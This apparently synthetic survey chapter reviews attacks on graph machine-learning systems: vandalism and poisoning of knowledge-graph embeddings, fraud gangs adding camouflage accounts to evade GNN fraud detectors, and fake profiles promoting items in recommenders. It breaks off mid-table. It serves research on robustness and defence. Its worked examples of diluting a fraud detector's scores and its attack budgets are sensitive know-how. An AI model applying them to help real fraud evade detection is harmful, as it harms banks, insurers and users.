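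Most of this vandalism wouldn't affect a KGE model. About 57% of the known cases changed names and descriptions, which models such as TransE and DistMult don't use. Another 40% changed structured content (triples and links to Wikipedia articles). If the missed cases follow the same pattern, vandals made about 160,000 structured edits in two years. Wikidata had more than 50 million triples at the time, so these edits would have corrupted only about 0.3% of the graph even if nobody had reversed them.

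Banning anonymous edits would probably protect the triples less than it seems. Anonymous users made 86% of the edits that administrators reversed, but they mostly changed text and Wikipedia links. Vandals with accounts changed triples more often.

Heindorf and colleagues measured how often vandalism happens, not how long it stays. *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (Heindorf, 2016) lists late detection as one of the problems, at a time when people were making more than 2 million manual edits a month. A false triple matters for a KGE model if it is present when the developers copy the graph for training, even if someone reverses the edit an hour later.

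Software can help reviewers decide what to check, but it raises many false alarms. The best detector in a 2017 competition had a ROC-AUC of 0.947 (Heindorf, 2017, *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*), meaning it would rate a case of vandalism as more suspicious than an honest edit about 95% of the time. But honest edits are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The detector's PR-AUC, roughly the average share of flagged edits that are vandalism, was only 0.458.

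### Random errors

Vandals don't usually choose their edits to damage a machine-learning model, so random corruption is a reasonable first test. In *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested five KGE models on five graphs. The graphs were FB15k-237, WN18RR, KINSHIP (family ties in an Aboriginal Australian community), UMLS (medical terms) and NELL-995-h100 (facts that a program gathered from the web). They gave between 1% and 64% of the examples in each training batch a random new head or relation.

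The models tolerated a surprising amount of corruption. On four of the graphs, the accuracy of nearly all the models didn't clearly fall until 32% of the examples were wrong, although two models had already lost a good deal of accuracy on FB15k-237 at 8%. On NELL-995-h100, the errors had little or no effect. Small amounts of corruption sometimes raised the MRR, which Kapoor and colleagues attribute to the errors keeping the models from fitting the training data too closely.

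These results may understate how far accuracy falls when a stored graph is corrupted. The errors seem to have differed between batches, so a model that saw a false version of a fact in one batch could still see the true version in another. But a false triple in a stored graph is present throughout training.

Kapoor and colleagues also tried reversing the labels that tell a model which tails are correct. For "Einstein, born in", the reversed labels mark every place except Ulm as correct. On the three larger graphs, reversing the labels on 0.1% of the training examples brought the MRR close to zero. But each reversal on WN18RR adds more than 40,000 false triples, so 0.1% amounts to about 3.5 million false triples in a graph with 87,000 true ones. Someone with access to the training code could do this, but an ordinary contributor to the graph couldn't.

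### Choosing edits from the model's scores

An attacker may do more damage by choosing which facts to corrupt. Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Turns Against You*, consider an attacker who can't inspect a model but can submit triples to it and see their scores, as a public prediction service might allow. The attacker can also edit the graph before the developers next train the model.

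The attacker uses the model's scores to sort the training triples from least to most plausible and divides them into ten equal groups. They pick one group, choose triples from it at random and replace the head, relation or tail of each with a random alternative. Each edit replaces a true fact with a false one, so the number of triples stays the same.

Memariani and colleagues tested this on eight KGE models and the same five graphs, altering 2%, 4% or 6% of the training triples. They trained a surrogate model to supply the scores, rather than querying a live service, and then trained the attacked models on the altered graphs. They repeated each test with six random starting points and compared the results with those from edits spread at random over the whole graph.

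The paper reports 9,792 training runs, but the design it describes would need 1,632 runs per graph, or 8,160 for five graphs. Six graphs would need exactly 9,792, so the reported total may include a graph that the paper leaves out.

The table shows the percentage fall in MRR, averaged over the eight models. A fall from 0.30 to 0.27, for example, counts as 10%. For the score-guided attack, the figures use whichever of the ten groups lowered each model's MRR the most.

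| Graph | Average number of training triples an entity appears in | 2% altered, random | 2% altered, score-guided | 6% altered, random | 6% altered, score-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 164 | 3.3% | 5.8% | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| UMLS | 77 | 4.7% | 6.7% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| FB15k-237 | 37 | 2.6% | 5.4% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| NELL-995-h100 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| WN18RR | 4.2 | 3.7% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 19.4% |

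On FB15k-237, altering 6% of the triples at random lowered the MRR by 4.4% to 9.3%, depending on the model, while score-guided edits lowered it by 4.9% to 12.4%. The largest drop was on WN18RR, where DualE, a model that represents each relation as a combined rotation and shift, lost 44.5% of its MRR to score-guided edits and 30.9% to random ones. DualE accounts for much of the average loss on that graph. Without it, the averages at 6% would be 15.9% for score-guided edits and 11.3% for random ones.

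Which group did the most damage depended on how dense the graph was. On KINSHIP, UMLS and FB15k-237, where each entity appears in many triples, the most damaging group usually had fairly high scores, but not the highest. On NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR, it more often had low or middling scores.

Memariani and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a triple's plausibility from its influence. In a dense graph, a low-scoring triple is one the model has largely failed to learn, so corrupting it changes little. A triple with a very high score often has many others supporting it. If the graph records that Sam and Joe share an address, an employer and three accounts, corrupting one of these facts leaves plenty of evidence that they know each other. Corrupting triples that score just below the top does more damage because the model relies on them but has less other evidence to use in their place.

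In a sparse graph, a triple may have a low score because the model was trained on very few triples about its entities. If Sam appears in only two triples, corrupting one of them removes half the evidence about him and replaces it with a falsehood. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. To do so, researchers would need to measure how much other evidence supports the triples in each group.

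### How much the scores really help

The comparison with random edits favours the score-guided attack. For each model, graph and budget, the table reports the worst of ten results for that attack but only one result for random edits. Even if the scores contained no useful information, the worst of ten results would usually be worse than a single result.

This effect can be large. The highest of ten random draws is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the results for the ten groups varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the worst would exceed the average by about 3 points, which is close to the 2.9-point advantage of score-guided edits on FB15k-237 at 6%.

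Random edits still did more harm than score-guided edits in five of the 120 comparisons. On UMLS at 6%, they lowered the MRR of RotatE, a model that treats relations as rotations, by 10.1%, compared with 6.3% for the most damaging score group. More edits didn't always do more harm. Keci, a model that generalises DistMult and ComplEx, lost 12.9% on FB15k-237 when score-guided edits altered 2% of the triples, but 11.8% when they altered 6%. Differences of a few points between individual results therefore don't mean much.

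Memariani and colleagues provide better evidence that the scores help somewhat. They also compared every score group with random edits, using matched starting points. They ran 1,200 comparisons, so a few dozen would look statistically significant by chance. Chance results would be spread evenly, but the significant ones cluster in neighbouring groups and vary with the graph's density. The scores probably help an attacker find influential triples, but less than the table suggests. A fairer test would choose the most damaging group in one set of runs and measure its effect in another.

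The attacker also needs many edits to corrupt a large graph. Altering 2% of a graph the size of Wikidata in 2014 would take a million edits, about six times the estimated number of structured edits made by all Wikidata vandals over two years. Altering 2% of UMLS, which has 5,216 training triples, would take 104. Small specialist graphs are therefore much more exposed to this kind of attack than large public ones, unless the attacker can automate the edits without anyone noticing.

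### Choosing edits from logical rules

An attacker who can read the graph can choose edits without any scores. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) choose edits with NCRL, a program that learns logical rules from a graph and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. One such rule is that a person born in a city was born in the country where that city is located.

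To choose which triples to delete, the attacker takes the 50 rules with the highest confidence for each relation and finds the existing triples they predict. Each triple's score combines the confidences of the rules that predict it, and the attacker deletes the triples with the highest scores. The remaining data contains fewer cases in which the rules hold, so a model trained on it is less likely to learn them.

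For additions, the attacker creates false rules. They take one of the least confident rules for a relation and replace one of its conditions with a related one. The rule about birthplaces might become "if a person studied in a city and the city is in a country, then the person was born in that country". Applying this to the graph produces false triples that look reasonable. To choose the replacement, the attacker calculates how often two relations involve the same entities:

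correlation of r with r′ = (entities that have both r and r′) / (entities that have r)

If 100 entities have a "born in" link and 80 of them also have a "studied in" link, the correlation is 0.8. Replacing "is in" with a relation that has a low correlation with it, such as "has job", would produce a rule that applies to nothing, because a city doesn't have a job.

Zhao and colleagues tested edits equal to 10% of the training triples. They attacked seven models: three KGE models that learn from individual facts, two that use GNNs (R-GCN and CompGCN), and two that learn rules (RNNLogic and NCRL itself). The table gives the MRR.

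| Graph and model | No attack | Random deletion | Rule-based deletion | Random addition | Rule-based addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| FB15k-237, R-GCN | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| FB15k-237, CompGCN | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
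| FB15k-237, RNNLogic | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| FB15k-237, NCRL | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| WN18RR, R-GCN | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| WN18RR, CompGCN | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| WN18RR, RNNLogic | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
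| WN18RR, NCRL | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

On FB15k-237, the rules gave the attacker little advantage over random deletion, except against the two models that learn rules themselves. One of these is NCRL, and its result partly reflects the choice of attack, since the attacker's rules also came from NCRL. When Zhao and colleagues took the rules from RNNLogic instead, the deletions raised the share of correct answers that NCRL ranked in its top ten from 54% to 56%.

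Rule-based additions were much more effective on WN18RR, where they lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.39 to 0.24, while random additions had almost no effect. The rule-based result is more worrying than the results for deletions because more attackers can add facts than delete them. However, DistMult still ranked 48% of the correct answers in its top ten, down from 53% before the attack. Someone who reads all ten answers would notice little difference, but a program that uses only the first would make many more mistakes.

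The two GNN models held up well against additions but not deletions. R-GCN's accuracy fell sharply as Zhao and colleagues increased the deletions to 25% of the graph, probably because it relies on each entity having enough neighbours.

An attack that works well against one prediction doesn't necessarily work well at lowering average accuracy. Zhao and colleagues adapted the single-edit method of comparing directions by giving it random training triples as targets. On WN18RR, its deletions lowered accuracy less than random deletions did for every model except NCRL.

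It isn't clear whether an attacker does better using rules or scores. Memariani and colleagues didn't run the rule-based attack, partly because its code wasn't public, and the two papers use different models, budgets and kinds of edit.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Few researchers have studied untargeted attacks, which aim to lower overall accuracy. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2025) surveys work published up to September 2024 and covers mainly targeted attacks and methods for coping with accidental errors. It discusses only two papers on untargeted attacks, one by Zhao and colleagues and one by Kapoor and colleagues, and identifies only one defence designed to stop deliberate attacks on KGE models. The survey leaves out GNNs, which have a much larger literature.

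Sharma and colleagues found no work on whether KGE models stay accurate when the graph changes over time or when much of it is missing. These gaps also matter for security. A bank's graph changes every day, for example, and a fall in accuracy caused by an attacker is hard to recognise if nobody knows how much accuracy normally varies with those changes.

A targeted attack may not noticeably lower overall accuracy. If an attacker pushes one of a bank's 1,000 test facts from rank 1 to rank 1,000, the MRR drops by about 0.001, for example from 0.35 to 0.349. The attacker would have to do this to about 15 facts to lower the MRR by 4.4%, the smallest drop that random edits caused on FB15k-237 at 6% corruption.

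The bank could instead keep a list of the predictions it cares about and check their ranks each time it retrains the model. But these ranks can also change without an attack. Sharma and colleagues describe a study by Zhu and colleagues, who trained KGE models with different random starting points and settings and found that models with nearly the same accuracy could give conflicting answers to the same question. The bank would therefore need to train several models on a trusted copy of the graph to learn how much each rank normally varies. If the link between Sam and Joe ranks between 1st and 3rd in all of them and then drops to 40th after an update, the bank should check what changed in the graph.

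## Testing fraud detectors against colluding accounts

A fraud detector labels accounts, reviews or insurance claims as fraudulent or legitimate. The detectors in this section are GNNs, so each node's label depends partly on its neighbours. This helps detection because fraudsters who work together tend to be connected, but it also lets them influence their own labels. When they open accounts, post reviews or choose whom to pay, they add nodes or edges to the graph.

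### How fraudsters add to the graph

The most common test graph, YelpChi, contains about 46,000 Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats each review as a node and links two reviews if the same user wrote them, if they give the same business the same star rating, or if they are about the same business and appeared in the same month. Anyone who posts a five-star review of a restaurant therefore links it to every other five-star review of that restaurant. The labels come from Yelp's own filter, so a "fraudulent" review is one that Yelp filtered out.

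Financial graphs are similar. *Pick and Choose* (Liu, Ao and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a credit service run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Its graph links two users if they trade with each other, transfer money, log in on the same device, or have a social tie such as being relatives or workmates. A user can easily decide whom to pay and which phone to use, but not who their relatives are.

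Alibaba has also used a graph of shared devices to detect insurance fraud. *Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning* (2020) reports that over 80% of the accounts the system flagged were fraudulent, and that it covered 44% more suspicious accounts than Alibaba's previous rule-based classifier. A gang that knows about such a system could avoid it by giving each member a separate phone, although this costs money, unlike posting a review.

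### Hiding among legitimate accounts

Researchers call this kind of concealment camouflage. Dou and colleagues distinguish two forms. In feature camouflage, fraudsters change their own records, for example by putting special characters in a fake review or generating its text with a language model. In relation camouflage, they connect to many legitimate users or post ordinary reviews alongside the fake ones. Liu and colleagues add that financial fraudsters may avoid trading with each other, so that exposing one doesn't lead to the others.

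Relation camouflage works by dilution. Suppose a simple detector averages the suspicion scores of an account's neighbours and flags the account if the average is at least 0.5. Sam's account has five neighbours, each with a score of 0.7, so the detector flags it. Sam's associates then open three accounts that look entirely innocent, with scores of 0, and connect them to his. The average falls to

(5 × 0.7 + 3 × 0) / 8 = 0.44

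and the detector no longer flags Sam, although nothing about him or his original neighbours has changed. If he had started with 50 such neighbours, his associates would have needed 21 new accounts. A detector that used the median instead of the mean would still give 0.7 after three additions, which is the idea behind robust averaging, a defence that a later section tests. Real GNNs average feature vectors rather than scores, and also use the account's own features, but new neighbours can shift their predictions in the same way.

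Most neighbours of fake reviews in YelpChi are legitimate. Dou and colleagues found that two reviews by the same user had the same label about 90% of the time, but only 5% of a fake review's neighbours with the same star rating were also fake. They interpret low values like this as a sign of successful camouflage, but acknowledge that the rarity of fraud also contributes.

The rarity of fraud may explain most of the low share of fake neighbours. About 14.5% of the reviews are fake, so even if links had nothing to do with honesty, only around 14.5% of a fake review's neighbours would be fake. *Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports 19% for the same links, slightly above that level, while the 5% reported by Dou and colleagues is below it. The two groups evidently counted differently. The figures therefore don't establish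 that fraudsters deliberately sought out legitimate neighbours, though the problem for the detector is the same whether or not they did.

Some company researchers report that fraudsters hide on purpose. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the search company Baidu, describe a fraudulent website in Baidu's data that disguises itself by connecting to legitimate ones. Dou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paid reviewers probed the graphs that defenders used and adjusted their behaviour.

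To show that fraudsters adapted to a particular detector, the operator would need to compare detection rates before and after launch, using fraud confirmed by other means. Alibaba's 80% precision doesn't show whether fraudsters adapted, because precision counts only flagged accounts, and those who adapted successfully wouldn't be flagged. Operators also have a reason not to publish such data, since fraudsters would learn from it which tactics work.

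### Detectors designed for camouflage

Dou and colleagues designed a detector, CARE-GNN, that discards neighbours that don't resemble the node under examination. A small classifier first predicts each node's label from its own features. The distance between two nodes is the difference between their predictions:

distance = |prediction for node − prediction for neighbour|

For each type of link, CARE-GNN ranks a node's neighbours by this distance, keeps the closest ones and averages them. It keeps half of the neighbours at first. During training, this share rises by 0.02 if the selected neighbours have become closer on average since the last round, and falls by 0.02 if they haven't.

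Suppose the classifier gives Sam a score of 0.7. His five original neighbours are at distance 0, and the three new ones are at distance 0.7. If CARE-GNN keeps half of the eight, it keeps four of the originals, and the average stays at 0.7.

The filter has two weaknesses. It keeps the same share of neighbours for every node, however unsuitable they are. If a fraudster has ten neighbours and only two are fraudulent, keeping five leaves at least three legitimate ones. The filter also depends on the small classifier, so new accounts can get through if the classifier scores them as similar to Sam.

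PC-GNN, a detector by Liu and colleagues, measures distance similarly but discards every neighbour beyond a fixed distance. To deal with fraudsters who avoid each other, it also adds links during training between known fraudulent nodes with similar predictions. It can't add these links for an account whose label is unknown, so they probably help the model learn what fraud looks like more than they help it connect a new suspect to a gang. PC-GNN also picks fraudulent nodes more often for training, since they may be very rare. In one Alibaba dataset, only 0.5% of users had defaulted on their credit.

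Wang and colleagues' GAGA keeps all the neighbours but sorts them into three groups: known fraudulent, known legitimate and unlabelled. It averages each group separately, so legitimate neighbours can't dilute the fraudulent ones. It does this for each type of link, and again for neighbours two links away. On YelpChi, which has three types of link, this produces 18 averages. A transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, then learns how much weight to give each average.

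New accounts have no labels, so they join the unlabelled group. If Sam's five original neighbours are known fraudsters, the average of the fraudulent group stays at 0.7 no matter how many accounts his associates open. But if the original neighbours are also unlabelled, all eight accounts are in the same group, and its average falls to 0.44 as before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GAGA becomes ordinary averaging when a node has very few labelled neighbours. On YelpChi, its PR-AUC was 0.80 when 40% of the reviews had training labels, but only 0.31 when 1% did.

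Without an attack, these designs clearly outperform a GCN (graph convolutional network), a basic GNN that averages all of a node's neighbours. In Wang and colleagues' tests on YelpChi, PR-AUC was 0.22 for the GCN, 0.40 for CARE-GNN, 0.48 for PC-GNN and 0.80 for GAGA. Another detector, H²-FDetector, reached 0.55. *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026) explains that H²-FDetector models links between similar nodes separately from links between dissimilar ones, so it can still learn from a fraudster's legitimate neighbours.

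Wang and colleagues also tested detectors on a graph of 13 million websites from Baidu. GAGA reached a PR-AUC of 0.92, while the GCN reached 0.53, barely better than the 0.51 of a model that ignored links. The available code for CARE-GNN and PC-GNN failed to run on a graph this large. Bahi judges that companies seldom deploy the top models on public leaderboards, and problems of scale like this are probably part of the reason. Results on these detectors may therefore not carry over to the systems that banks and websites use.

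### Simulating an attack by a gang

Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) attacked all three detectors in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*. In their scenario, a gang adds new nodes to the graph so that the detector will label the gang's existing fraudulent nodes as legitimate. The researchers describe their study as the first to investigate how vulnerable GNN-based fraud detectors are to such attacks.

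They simulated three kinds of fraud:

- Fake news: the nodes are news articles, with links between articles that several of the same Twitter users shared. A gang consists of the fake articles that one user tweeted.
- Fake reviews: the graph is YelpChi. A gang consists of fake reviews by the same user, or of the same business in the same month.
- Insurance fraud: the nodes are medical insurance claims from an unnamed company. Experts at the company helped to define the links and the gangs.

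The insurance gangs are probably the most realistic examples of collusion. Someone who tweets several fake articles may be gullible rather than colluding, and two fake reviews of the same restaurant in the same month may come from people who have never met.

In the first two graphs, the gang can add new nodes equal to 5% of the number of nodes that are in the gang or directly linked to it. In the insurance graph, it can add 20%. Every gang can add at least one node, and a cap stops large gangs from adding too many. Another limit keeps the new nodes from having unusually many links. The table shows the resulting budgets.

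| | Fake news | Fake reviews | Insurance fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the graph | 16,488 | 45,900 | 122,792 |
| Fraudulent nodes | 3,898 | 6,656 | 1,264 |
| Average gang size in the test set | 11.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Average number of new nodes per gang | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| Average number of new links per gang | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |
| New links per new node, approximately | 45 | 83 | 7 |

These budgets are large compared with the gang, even though they are small compared with the whole graph. To hide five fake reviews, the attacker adds about 25 more. That may be practical for reviews, but adding 19 insurance claims to hide five or six would be difficult, since each new claim would presumably need a policyholder and medical paperwork.

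The attacker can see the original graph and some of the labels but has no access to the detector, so they train a GCN as a surrogate and use it to plan the attack. This is an evasion attack, so the detector isn't retrained after the new nodes appear. Choi and colleagues call the setting black-box, but as in the black-box attacks on link prediction, the attacker knows more than a bank's customer would.

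The attack, called MonTi, plans all of a gang's new nodes together, including their features and links, to lower the gang's fraud scores on the surrogate as far as possible. Earlier methods for adding several nodes place them one at a time and give each the same number of links, whereas MonTi can give some many links and others only a few. The attack takes little computation; training and running it on the fake-news graph took about 28 minutes on one graphics card.

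### How much fraud the detectors missed

The table shows the percentage of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector labelled as legitimate. In the last column, the surrogate had the same design as the detector, but Choi and colleagues trained it separately.

| Graph and detector | Before the attack | After an attack planned on a GCN | After an attack planned on the detector's own design |
|---|---|---|---|
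| Fake news, CARE-GNN | 48% | 88% | 90% |
| Fake news, PC-GNN | 56% | 89% | 90% |
| Fake news, GAGA | 22% | 41% | 47% |
| Fake reviews, CARE-GNN | 30% | 56% | 32% |
| Fake reviews, PC-GNN | 59% | 94% | 70% |
| Fake reviews, GAGA | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Insurance fraud, CARE-GNN | 16% | 19% | 27% |
| Insurance fraud, PC-GNN | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| Insurance fraud, GAGA | 16% | 27% | 35% |

The fake-news results are the most alarming. An attacker who knew nothing about CARE-GNN's filter still raised the share of fake articles that CARE-GNN missed from 48% to 88%. GAGA missed fewer, but its share also rose, from 22% to 41%.

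Some of these detectors were already poor before the attack. PC-GNN missed 59% of the fake reviews and mislabelled 17% of the other reviews. Few operators would rely on such a detector, so the increase to 94% missed after the attack is weak evidence of how a good detector would perform. The results for GAGA, and for all three detectors on insurance claims, are more informative because those detectors caught most of the fraud before the attack.

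Knowing the detector's design didn't always help the attacker. On the review graph, attacks planned using a GCN did much more damage to CARE-GNN and PC-GNN than attacks planned using copies of those detectors. A likely reason is that both detectors discard neighbours. When a copy discards a new node, the attacker gets no useful feedback from it, whereas a GCN responds to every new node. Attacks on link prediction showed a similar pattern.

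The fraud detectors' special designs offer some protection. On the insurance graph, an attack planned on one GCN and carried out against another raised the share of fraud missed from 28% to 99%. None of the three detectors missed more than 35% on that graph, even when the attack was planned on a model of the same design.

### Why the damage varied so much

Choi and colleagues attribute the differences between graphs to their structure and features. The fake-news graph is dense and has large gangs, which gives the attacker many ways to arrange links. Its features are also continuous, so the attacker can adjust them freely, while an insurance claim has 1,611 features that can take only certain fixed values.

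The attackers' link budgets probably matter as well. A new insurance claim could have about 7 links, compared with 45 for a news article and 83 for a review. The insurance results may therefore partly reflect a weaker attacker rather than a stronger detector, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

Larger gangs were better at hiding. Choi and colleagues grouped the fake-news gangs by how many nodes were in the gang or directly linked to it. For gangs with at most 10 such nodes, the share of fraud that CARE-GNN missed rose from 48% to 59%, and GAGA's share rose from 16% to 28%. For gangs with more than 1,000, CARE-GNN's share rose from 55% to 99%, and GAGA's from 29% to 56%. Choi and colleagues suggest that CARE-GNN and PC-GNN are especially vulnerable to large gangs because they check neighbours individually and don't look for patterns across the group.

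However, under the 5% rule, every gang in the smallest group could add only one node, while the largest gangs could add dozens. The comparison therefore can't show whether large gangs are harder to catch than small ones that add the same number of nodes. The results for the smallest group show that a single new node can be enough to hide some fraud.

An attack can do much of its damage without optimising every detail. In one test on the fake-news graph, Choi and colleagues copied the new nodes' features from randomly chosen articles and optimised only the links. CARE-GNN still missed 78% of the fake articles, compared with 89% under the full attack in the same set of tests. It missed 80% when the features were optimised and the links were random. Copied features worked less well against GAGA, which missed 26%, compared with 44% under the full attack. A fraudster who can't fine-tune their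 features may therefore have little success against GAGA but could still do considerable harm to CARE-GNN.

Fraudsters may also have less control over links than the simulation assumes. MonTi chooses each link separately, but in the Yelp graph, a new five-star review automatically links to every other five-star review of the same restaurant. The simulated attack also sets the features directly, within the range found in the original data, whereas a real reviewer would have to write a review that produced them. Some of the simulated attacks may therefore be impossible to reproduce by posting reviews. A more realistic test would let the attacker choose actions, such as which restaurant to review and when, and would then build the links from those actions by the normal rules.

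Overall accuracy is almost no help in detecting these attacks, as with targeted attacks on link prediction. The share of other nodes that the detectors mislabelled changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every case. An operator would do better to look for the new accounts than to monitor accuracy.

### Graphs with several types of link

Choi and colleagues treated all links as the same type and left graphs with several link types for future work. On YelpChi, this removes some of the most useful information, because links between reviews by the same user are the best guide to fraud but make up only about 1.3% of all links.

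Suppose a fake review has 4 neighbouring reviews by the same user, each with a suspicion score of 0.7, and 296 other neighbours with scores of 0.1. The average over all 300 is 0.11, so the same user's reviews barely affect the result. A detector that averages each type of link separately still gets 0.7 from those reviews. CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA all do this when the graph has several types of link, so the simulation probably made them easier to fool. GAGA's ROC-AUC on YelpChi was 0.94 in the original tests with three types of link, but 0.90 before the attack in the tests by Choi and colleagues. The two groups also divided the data differently, so this comparison is only approximate.

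Separate link types don't rule out dilution, because a fraudster can post honest reviews from the same account, which adds legitimate neighbours through same-user links. But this takes more work than opening new accounts, and the high share of same-user links that join reviews with the same label suggests that few fraudsters in YelpChi did it. The protection is greatest when at least one type of link is hard to create. In insurance fraud, for example, links through a hospital are harder to fake than links through a phone, because a gang can buy more phones but can't easily invent a hospital.

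Better use of text could give detectors evidence that isn't diluted by new links. *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* says that GNN-based detectors typically use shallow or fixed text features, which limits what they can learn from product reviews. But fraudsters also write reviews, and Dou and colleagues warned in 2020 that fraudsters could use language models to write them.

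### Wrong labels and retraining

In the simulation, the detector uses the original dataset's labels unchanged. In practice, some labels depend on what users do. For a graph of Amazon product reviews, Dou and colleagues labeled users as legitimate if more than 80% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful" and as fraudulent if less than 20% were. Members of a gang could therefore be labeled legitimate by voting for each other's reviews.

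Wrong labels could harm all three detectors. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN train their filters on labels, and GAGA is more directly exposed because it also uses the labels of an account's neighbours when it makes a prediction. Suppose a gang runs an account that behaves well until investigators mark it as legitimate. If the account then connects to Sam, GAGA groups it with his known legitimate neighbours, where it may count in his favour. The simulation doesn't test this, because the new nodes in MonTi are unlabelled.

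Retraining could help or hurt the detector. Choi and colleagues chose an evasion attack partly because they consider poisoning the training data difficult and resource-intensive. But the gang's new accounts may still be in the graph when the operator next trains the detector, in which case they become part of its training data whether or not the gang intended this. If investigators have caught the accounts by then, their links to Sam become evidence against him, and GAGA groups them with his known fraudulent neighbours. If investigators have wrongly marked them as legitimate, the detector learns from the wrong labels.

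How long an attack has to work depends on the type of fraud. An insurance fraud ring needs to escape detection only until the company pays the claim, so retraining the detector a month later may be too late. A fake review has to stay online to be useful, which gives the site's operator more chances to catch it.

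## Testing recommenders against fake profiles and altered item data

People can coordinate accounts to promote a product as well as to hide fraud. A recommender selects which films, books or products to show each user, mostly by learning from clicks, purchases and ratings. Sellers gain when more users see their items, and on many sites anyone can open an account and click on items.

### How a recommender uses facts about items

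Matrix factorisation, a common recommendation method, gives each user a vector p and each item a vector q, and scores an item for a user by the dot product of the two. Training raises the scores of items the user has chosen above those of items drawn at random. The method works poorly for new items, because there is little or no data to learn their vectors from.

Developers can fill the gap with a knowledge graph of facts about the items, such as a film's director or a product's maker. A KGE model learns a vector e for each item from these facts, and one simple way to use it is to add it to the item's own vector:

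q′ = e + q

Suppose a user's vector is (0.8, 0.2) and a new film's own vector is (0.1, 0.1), so the score is 0.10. If the film's facts give the vector e = (0.6, 0.2), adding it to the film's own vector gives (0.7, 0.3) and raises the score to 0.62.

False facts can undo this. *Trustworthiness-aware knowledge graph representation for recommendation* (Ge, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who has watched *Forrest Gump* and two *Back to the Future* films, all directed by Robert Zemeckis. The recommender should suggest *Death Becomes Her*, another Zemeckis film, but it may not if the graph names Christopher Nolan as the director. In the example above, if a false director changed e to (0.1, 0.7), the film's score would fall to 0.32.

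An attacker can therefore change q by creating fake users or change e by altering facts. Creating fake users requires only accounts, while altering facts requires a way to write to the graph. Sellers often have one because they fill in the details of their own products. A recommender that takes its facts from Wikidata also picks up any vandalism that hasn't been removed.

### How invented users promote an item

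In a shilling attack, an attacker adds fake profiles to a recommender's data. Each profile is a list of items with clicks or ratings. It contains the target item, which the attacker wants to promote, and filler items, which make the account look ordinary and connect the target to other items. For example, one simple recommender treats two items as similar if the same people like them. If ten fake accounts like both the target and a popular thriller, the recommender becomes more likely to show the target to the thriller's real fans.

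Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) write in their survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, that sellers typically use targeted attacks, while a rival platform may prefer an untargeted one. They add that attackers are limited by their knowledge, their budget and the need to avoid detection.

The usual measure of an attack's success is the hit ratio, the share of real users whose recommendations include the target item. If the item is recommended to 5 of 1,000 users before the attack and 50 afterwards, the hit ratio rises tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05, but 950 users still don't see the item. The hit ratio also depends on the length of the recommendation list and the number of candidate items, so figures from different experiments are often not comparable.

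### Using a public item graph to choose the fake clicks

Attackers can exploit the item graph without changing it. Facts about films and books are public, and they suggest which items appeal to the same people. *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022) presents KGAttack, an attack based on this idea. The attacker can't see the recommender's design or training data, but can add fake users and read the recommendations that 50 other accounts receive.

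KGAttack builds each profile one item at a time, starting with the target. At each step it picks an item already in the profile, finds other items within two links of it in the graph (such as films with the same actor) and adds one of them. After every three profiles, the attacker checks how many of the 50 accounts now have the target on their lists. KGAttack uses this feedback to improve its later choices, a method known as reinforcement learning.

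Chen and colleagues allowed 75 fake profiles, enough for 25 rounds of feedback. Those profiles equalled about 1.3% of the number of real users on MovieLens-1M (films), 0.6% on Book-Crossing (books) and 4% on Last.FM (musicians). Each profile contained 16 items on the film and book datasets and 4 on the musician dataset. The targets were ten obscure items from each dataset, each with fewer than ten interactions.

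The main tests were attacks on PinSage, a GNN that computes vectors from the graph of users and items. PinSage wasn't retrained, so these were evasion attacks. The table shows the share of 500 real users who had the target item in their top 20 recommendations. PoisonRec is an earlier attack that also learns from feedback but doesn't use facts about items.

| Attack | Uses item graph | Uses feedback | Films | Books | Musicians |
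|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Target plus random items | No | No | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
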